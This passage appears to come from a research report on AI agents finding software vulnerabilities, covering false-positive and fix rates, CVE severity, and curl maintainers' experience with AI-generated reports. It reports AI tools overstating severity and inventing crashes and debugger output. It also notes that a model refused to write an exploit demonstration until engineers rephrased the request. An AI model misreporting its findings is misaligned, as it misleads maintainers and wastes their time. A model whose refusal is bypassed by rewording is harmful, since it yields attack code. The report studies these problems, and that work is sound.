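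Cloudflare's account contains no error rates. The only figures come from Anthropic's May update, which reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them High or Critical, with a false positive rate that Cloudflare's team considers better than that of human testers. This comparison is hard to evaluate without numbers. Cloudflare also had early access to the model as a Glasswing partner, and it sells products based on the defences that its post recommends.

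Cloudflare saw consistently more false positives in code written in C and C++, languages that leave memory management to the programmer. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, call memory errors particularly easy to verify, and all 112 memory bugs that an earlier Claude model had sent to Firefox's developers were real. Those researchers used a tool that detects memory errors while the program runs, whereas Cloudflare was describing the false positives its agents produced before the later checks. Agents probably suspect many memory errors that don't exist, and running the code exposes most of the mistakes.

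A proof may be missing because the agent refused to write one, rather than because it failed to find one. In one of Cloudflare's tests, Mythos Preview confirmed several serious memory bugs and then refused to write a demonstration attack. It answered differently when the engineers rephrased the request.

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the share of findings that firms confirm, although patches take time. The next table shows the fix rates that Lbath and colleagues collected and the result of the GitHub and Microsoft pilot. Big Sleep is Google's vulnerability-finding agent, and Trail of Bits runs the Patch the Planet program.

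| Program | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Maintainers fixed a much larger share of the reports from the two small programs than from the others. The lower shares don't measure precision, because a real flaw can wait months for a fix. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programs also differ in their targets, the age of the reports and the severity of the flaws. Low fix rates for bulk reports aren't new. Of the kernel bugs that syzbot, an older automated tool, reported from 2019 to 2023, only about a quarter had a fix within 90 days.

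### Severity in published records

Lbath and colleagues used the severity ratings in published CVE records to examine whether the flaws agents discover are less serious than they seem, as one might expect if agents overrate their findings. About 2,600 of these records name an AI system as the finder. Throughout 2026, the share of them rated High or Critical was about the same as for other records from the same issuers, the organisations that assign CVE numbers. Comparing within issuers matters because, as the disagreements over CVSS scores showed, different organisations rate the same flaw differently.

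This is compatible with the Glasswing results. A CVE record normally contains the rating an issuer published, not the one the agent first proposed. For the Temporal flaw, that means Low instead of Critical. Agents can therefore inflate their ratings and still find flaws about as severe as everyone else's, provided somebody corrects the ratings before publication.

The comparison covers only findings that somebody considered worth a CVE number, so it excludes the false and trivial ones. Anthropic and others also send their most serious findings first, which would raise the share of severe flaws in the AI group. An equal share of severe flaws in the records therefore does not prove that agents find them as often as other methods do.

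Missing credits make AI-found flaws and other flaws look more alike in severity than they are. Records that name an AI finder made up only 2.4 to 2.8% of each quarter's total in 2026, and most records name no tool, so the records without an AI credit must include many AI findings. Suppose 70% of AI-found flaws were High or Critical, compared with 50% of other flaws, and half of the records without an AI credit were AI findings. Then 60% of the records without an AI credit would be High or Critical, and a real difference of 20 points would look like 10.

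Lbath and colleagues work at the US standards agency NIST and two universities, so they have less commercial interest in the answer than Anthropic, VulnCheck or XBOW. They also found that the share of all CVE records rated High or Critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The rise remained when they compared only the same issuers and types of flaw. They think it is consistent with new tools finding severe flaws that had stayed hidden. Inflated ratings that issuers failed to correct could also have contributed, but the share rated High or Critical was similar for records with and without a named AI finder, which gives no sign of inflation.

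## What maintainers report and what rules they now set

For open-source software, the person who corrects an agent's inflated severity rating is usually a maintainer. The most detailed account of this work is from Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. Since 2025, he has described a change from reports of invented crashes to reports of real bugs that the finders wrongly call vulnerabilities.

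### Invented crashes and the end of curl's bounty

curl had paid for vulnerability reports since April 2019, as Stenberg recalled in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It paid $500 for a Low flaw and up to $10,000 for a Critical one. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk in which Stenberg blamed the top reward for the fact that every report arrived labelled critical.

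One of Stenberg's favourite examples is a May 2025 report of a new attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. It included a proof of concept, instructions for setting up the test and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. But the function supposedly at fault didn't exist in curl. The crash never happened either, and the debugger output was made up, according to the slides for Stenberg's later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He said he had wasted far too much time on the report because he was still inexperienced with this kind of fake. A language model can write a crash log as easily as a description of a crash, so the only quick way to expose such a report is to run the proof of concept.

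Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. Lbath and colleagues give a similar figure, about 5%, for 2025. If checking a report takes two hours, Stenberg's team went from spending 12 hours per real flaw to spending between 40 and 60.

The curl project tried milder measures first. It added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting they had used AI. It banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, though not enough.

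curl ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project concluded that bounties give people too strong an incentive to make up problems "in bad faith". Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes the project's threat to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time. curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Within a month, Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called that move a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne without the bounty.

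It is hard to tell whether ending the bounty helped. Four days afterwards, Stenberg posted that, based on early data, it might not make much difference. A member of his audience had seen a 600% rise in invented reports at a project that had never paid for reports. By spring, invented reports to curl had practically stopped. But Linux and GNOME developers describe the same improvement in 2026, which the end of curl's bounty can't have caused. Better models probably explain more of the improvement at curl than ending the bounty does.

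### Real bugs reported as vulnerabilities

Good reports took more work than bad ones. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May 2026 good reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, at more than one a day. For each one, the team has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the bug entered the code and explain it to the public. This takes hours to days per report, and longer for higher-quality reports, according to his slides. He was spending almost all his time on reports, and his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

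Most of these reports describe something real, but many of the bugs have no security impact. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that an average of about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 described what the project calls "just a bug". By then curl had stopped paying for reports, so bounties can't be the only reason people overclaim. Some reporters may still want credit for a CVE, and some probably believe their tools' output.

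Stenberg describes two common kinds of harmless bug. Some appear only when a program combines curl's options in a way that no real program is likely to. Others occur every time, so a developer would notice them before releasing anything. In both cases, an agent can show that the code misbehaves, but it is hard to name anyone the bug would harm. Stenberg adds that human reporters are also bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities.

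The scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed this problem on a small scale. Anthropic had offered access to the model through the Linux Foundation, but Stenberg's access never arrived, so someone who already had it scanned 178,000 lines of code for him. The results he received on May 6 included five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. The word amused Stenberg because only the AI had confirmed them.

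After several hours of work, the curl team concluded that only one of the five findings was a vulnerability, which they rated Low. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The code may well have behaved as reported in all three cases, but whether that was a flaw depended on what the curl project had promised its users.

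The model also classed about twenty findings from the same scan as ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. Mythos Preview was therefore much better at finding defects in curl than at recognising which ones mattered for security. But five security findings are too few to estimate an error rate, and this was a single scan of unusually well-tested code.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that those tools had an advantage because they ran first and found the easier bugs.

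A larger test came in November. Anthropic had launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans open-source projects that sign up. In Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company explained that it was finding candidate vulnerabilities faster than people could check them. curl joined, and on November 5 it received an automated e-mail announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one Medium and 44 Low. The curl team reached these verdicts:

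| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, rated Low | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

In the last case, the scanner had the problem backwards. Its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

An agent's precision on these 45 findings is 91% if any real defect counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. This difference helps explain why some maintainers remain unimpressed even though Anthropic reports that outside firms judged 94.2% of its reviewed findings to be real. The scanner's severity ratings were modest, and curl lowered only one of the five it confirmed. The scanner overclaimed by calling other findings vulnerabilities at all. Even a Low rating, the mildest of the four levels, overstates a harmless bug because it implies that the bug is a vulnerability.

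curl's standards had also changed. The project had started to raise its requirements for a Low vulnerability, so it might have accepted some of the 36 bugs a year earlier. This makes the 11% a slightly unfair comparison with earlier reports.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that OSS Scanner shifts the work of validation to maintainers. That seems fair in curl's case. Stenberg submitted each finding as a separate issue over several days to reduce the impact on his team. When he wrote about it, eleven of the real problems were still unfixed, and he thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

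But the same scanner had also found one of curl's worst flaws in years. In September, an Anthropic researcher used it to discover that a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out. They rated the flaw High rather than Critical because an attack needs so many specific conditions that a crash is much more likely than a takeover. Stenberg called the report and its reproduction package "awesome".

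This is why he rejects the advice to ignore AI reports. A project that refused them all would have missed this flaw too.

He also speaks highly of Aisle, a security company whose AI-assisted work has led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. He credits its "team of skilled humans" as well as its tools. That suggests human review before submission helps, but he doesn't say how many of Aisle's reports curl rejected.

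### What other projects report

Linux kernel developers noticed the change at about the same time. Willy Tarreau wrote in March 2026 that the kernel's security team was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier and about ten a week while invented reports were common. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. It had also begun to receive duplicate reports every day, in which two people had found the same bug using similar tools. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, said that month that the kernel's large team could handle the increase.

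GNOME, which makes a desktop environment for Linux, has had a more mixed experience. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) writes that most AI-generated vulnerability reports are now pretty good, but that they often exaggerate severity or include misleading claims. Some contain invented stack traces (the lists of function calls that a program prints when it crashes), which he calls "not the norm, but sadly also not uncommon". curl has seen almost none of this since spring. Catanzaro blames inexperienced people who paste a model's output without understanding it, so the difference may depend on who reports to each project.

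The most favourable figure is for wolfSSL, a company that makes encryption software and employs Stenberg, with 97% of its reports listed as confirmed by Lbath and colleagues. In a post on its response times, wolfSSL calls the recent AI reports "valid and meaningful" and says it still fixes vulnerabilities in about 36 hours on average. It received fewer reports than other projects, which it attributes to its long use of AI scanners on its own code. The number of CVEs per release grew almost geometrically between April 2025 and April 2026, but wolfSSL (2026) was starting to see signs that growth was slowing.

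wolfSSL's 97% and curl's 5% are hard to compare. curl's figure is for 2025, before the reports improved. wolfSSL's figure comes from an October 2026 post about its part in an Anthropic initiative, so it may cover only a particular group of reports. If wolfSSL counted every real defect as confirmed, the comparable figure for curl's OSS Scanner reports would be 91%, and most of the gap would disappear.

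Accounts like these are good evidence about workload and what annoys maintainers, but much weaker evidence about the agents. Stenberg says all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI, so he has no human-only reports from the same period to compare them with. Maintainers also see only what someone chose to send. They usually don't know which model found a flaw, how many findings the reporter discarded, or whether a person checked the rest.

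Maintainers can't easily notice understatement either. Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. But an agent that mistook a vulnerability for an ordinary bug would normally report it as one, and the security team might never assess it. The e-mail from OSS Scanner also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which curl had not yet analysed when Stenberg published his results. Any that are vulnerabilities would be examples of understatement.

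The projects that publish such accounts are also unusual. Stenberg pointed out in his talk that the median open-source project has one maintainer, and few of these maintainers have time to write about the reports they receive, let alone count them.

### What the rules ask a reporter to state

GitHub's bounty program has some of the most detailed new rules. *Raising the bar*, published in May 2026, requires a working proof of concept that demonstrates real exploitation and its impact. If a reporter writes that a flaw "could lead to" some harm without showing it, GitHub considers the report incomplete. It asks for a short summary, clear steps with supporting evidence, and a statement of what an attacker can achieve. It asks reporters to leave out everything else because long reports make the finding harder to spot.

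The accurate report about Crumbsheet, the recipe service from the first section, would easily fit this format. The recipe for zero servings is the proof, and the demonstrated impact is that one process stops for up to a second. The reporter would have to drop the takeover claim because they can't demonstrate it. GitHub might still decide that such a brief interruption isn't a significant security problem.

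According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google's program for open-source software also now requires stronger proof for some reward tiers, such as reproducing the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service, or getting a fix accepted. For Android and Chrome, Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google wants concrete proof, a feasible demonstration of an attack and ideally a suggested fix. The Android program now favours flaws that AI tools still struggle to find.

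The rules differ more on what the attacker may assume. GitHub says it often receives well-written, technically accurate reports of attacks in which a user must first choose to trust something malicious, for example by copying an attacker's code to their own computer. It generally doesn't treat these as flaws in its own security. CVSS can rate the same kind of attack High. For example, a flaw that gives an attacker full control once a user opens a malicious file scores 7.8. A reporter can therefore score a flaw correctly under CVSS and still have GitHub reject the report.

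curl's maintainers ask whether a flaw could hurt actual users or existing programs. Stenberg wants the project to refuse more reports that fail this test, but he can't refuse all minor ones. The CVE program has an appeals process, and if curl declines to give a real vulnerability a number, another organisation can do so.

Guidance also differs on whether finders should rate severity. GitHub asks for the impact and doesn't list a severity rating among the parts of a strong report. curl's maintainers decide the severity themselves, largely by comparing a flaw with others they have judged recently. They never publish CVSS scores because they don't think they can score flaws well that way. But since October 26, 2026, reporters have had to make a rough severity judgment too. They must post flaws they consider Low or Medium in the public issue tracker and send only High or Critical ones privately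 through HackerOne. If they are unsure, they can use HackerOne and ask.

curl's rules give reporters a small reason not to exaggerate severity. If someone reports a Medium-severity flaw through the private channel, curl closes the report as Informative, makes it public and asks the reporter to submit it again on GitHub. The reporter's reputation points don't change, so what they lose is mostly the time spent submitting twice.

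Underrating a flaw could do more harm than overrating it, because attackers can see a severe flaw in the public tracker before a fix exists. Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because researchers rarely understate their findings. In recent years, more than 90% of submissions could quickly be recognised as below High severity. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, and hopes that more people will help assess reports and check fixes. Anyone can now read curl's assessments and argue for a different rating.

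Rules on AI use vary the most. GitHub welcomes it and holds the human researcher responsible for accuracy. According to CSO Online, Google's open-source program no longer accepts AI-generated submissions. The security policy of Django, a framework for building websites, singles out inaccurate, misleading or fictitious content. Some GNOME maintainers prohibit AI-written reports. Catanzaro thinks such a ban has about the same effect as refusing all vulnerability reports, and he wants projects that keep the ban to leave GNOME's hosting service.

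A statement about AI use would have been informative in 2025, if reporters had been truthful. Now that almost every report involves AI, such a statement hardly helps a maintainer decide which report to open first. Knowing whether a person reproduced the result would be more useful.

The Linux kernel's developers use the same information for a different purpose. According to Lbath and colleagues, they now ask reporters to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while nobody else knows about it, and the daily duplicate reports suggest that others can soon find the same bug. Lbath and colleagues mention a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks of each other in October 2026. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended. The kernel's rule depends on how someone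 found the bug, whereas curl's maintainers decide by severity whether to handle a flaw in public.

### Whether requiring proof helps

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed responses to AI-driven vulnerability research, including requiring proof with each report. They found that two bounty programs, GitHub's and Google's open-source program, had adopted this requirement. It may well work, but they rated the evidence for it weak because nobody has published a test of it.

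Simply comparing reports from before and after the new rules would be misleading. Google announced its rule in March 2026 and GitHub in May, just as reports to curl and the Linux kernel were improving anyway. Google and GitHub could easily receive fewer false reports and credit their rules for a drop that had little to do with them. A better test would apply the requirement to some randomly chosen reporters first and compare their reports with everyone else's.

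Judging by curl's experience, such a test might find that requiring proof stops invented reports like the HTTP/3 attack, as long as somebody runs the proof, but lets through ordinary bugs. All 45 findings from OSS Scanner came with reproducers, yet 36 were ordinary bugs. GitHub's stricter requirement of demonstrated impact might have removed many of these, because a reporter can't easily demonstrate harm that no user would suffer.

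GitHub also now gives branded merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a fix but don't show a significant security impact. This should discourage people from sending many trivial findings. But it also gives them more reason to exaggerate minor flaws, so the rule depends on reviewers checking the demonstrated impact carefully.

The main objection is that such rules burden honest reporters, especially newcomers. Catanzaro calls vulnerability reporting "a public service, not an obligation". If maintainers ask for extra work, he expects most volunteers to move on to another project or publish the flaw somewhere else. He gives the example of someone who finds 100 security bugs in a GNOME project. Validating and reporting them already takes a lot of work, and rewriting every report by hand could take months. Stenberg also said in his talk that every way of limiting bad reports makes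 reporting harder for everyone.

According to Lbath and colleagues, 70% of the credits in 2026 CVE records that name a finder went to people or groups who had never received one before, up from 51% in 2025. A rule that drove many of these newcomers away could leave a lot of flaws unreported.

GitHub replies that researchers who already send good reports will notice no change except faster answers, and that newcomers should read the rules and put work into a proof of concept before submitting. Stenberg writes that a proof of concept used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work, but with AI it is now "just a prompt or two". Requiring one is a small burden for a crash like Crumbsheet's, but a much larger one for a newcomer who finds a serious memory error and can't build the attack that would show its impact.

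Someone still has to check the findings, which can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg's slides include an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them all would cost $128,000, or about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security has products to sell, and the half hour is an assumption, but even if checking took a tenth of that time, it would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

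Tarreau wants new rules that make reporters and their models do more of this work. That seems reasonable for tasks a model can do easily, such as running the proof on the current release. Catanzaro's objection is stronger against tasks that only a person can do, such as rewriting a long report. But a human-written summary of a few sentences would probably satisfy most maintainers. Stenberg asks for about that much, a first paragraph where a person briefly explains the problem.

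Lbath and colleagues recommend that people who use AI tools confirm every finding before sending it and suggest a fix. Finders should also disclose how much software they searched and how many reports they sent to get their results. The paper also recommends that bounty programs pay more for reviews and fixes than for further findings. Lbath and colleagues describe this advice as their own deduction, not tested against data.

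### One researcher's inflated report

In 2026, a bug bounty researcher published an audit of a report they had sent about a flaw in a desktop program. They had verified the flaw and could reproduce it on demand, but on rereading the report they found that they had made claims well beyond the evidence without noticing.

The report described the flaw as remote code execution, but the attacker needed local access. That mistake alone can raise a flaw's rating from High to Critical. The report also called the attack "zero-click", although the program had to be in a particular state. The researcher listed four categories of weakness to make the flaw look worse, and promised at the start that no claim was speculative, although several were.

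While the program was still assessing the report, the researcher sent a corrected version with more evidence. The program closed the original as Informative, saying it had no security impact. The researcher believes the exaggeration kept the program from properly considering the real flaw. That is plausible, but the program might have rejected an accurate report too.

The researcher then wrote a checklist that scores a report out of 35 and applied it to three of their own. The original report scored 11, the corrected version scored 27, and the next report, on a new flaw, scored 33 and was awaiting a decision. These scores can't show that the checklist predicts acceptance, since the same person designed it around the first failure and did all the scoring. The most useful finding is probably that the corrected version lost points for exaggerations that remained after the researcher believed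 they had removed them all.
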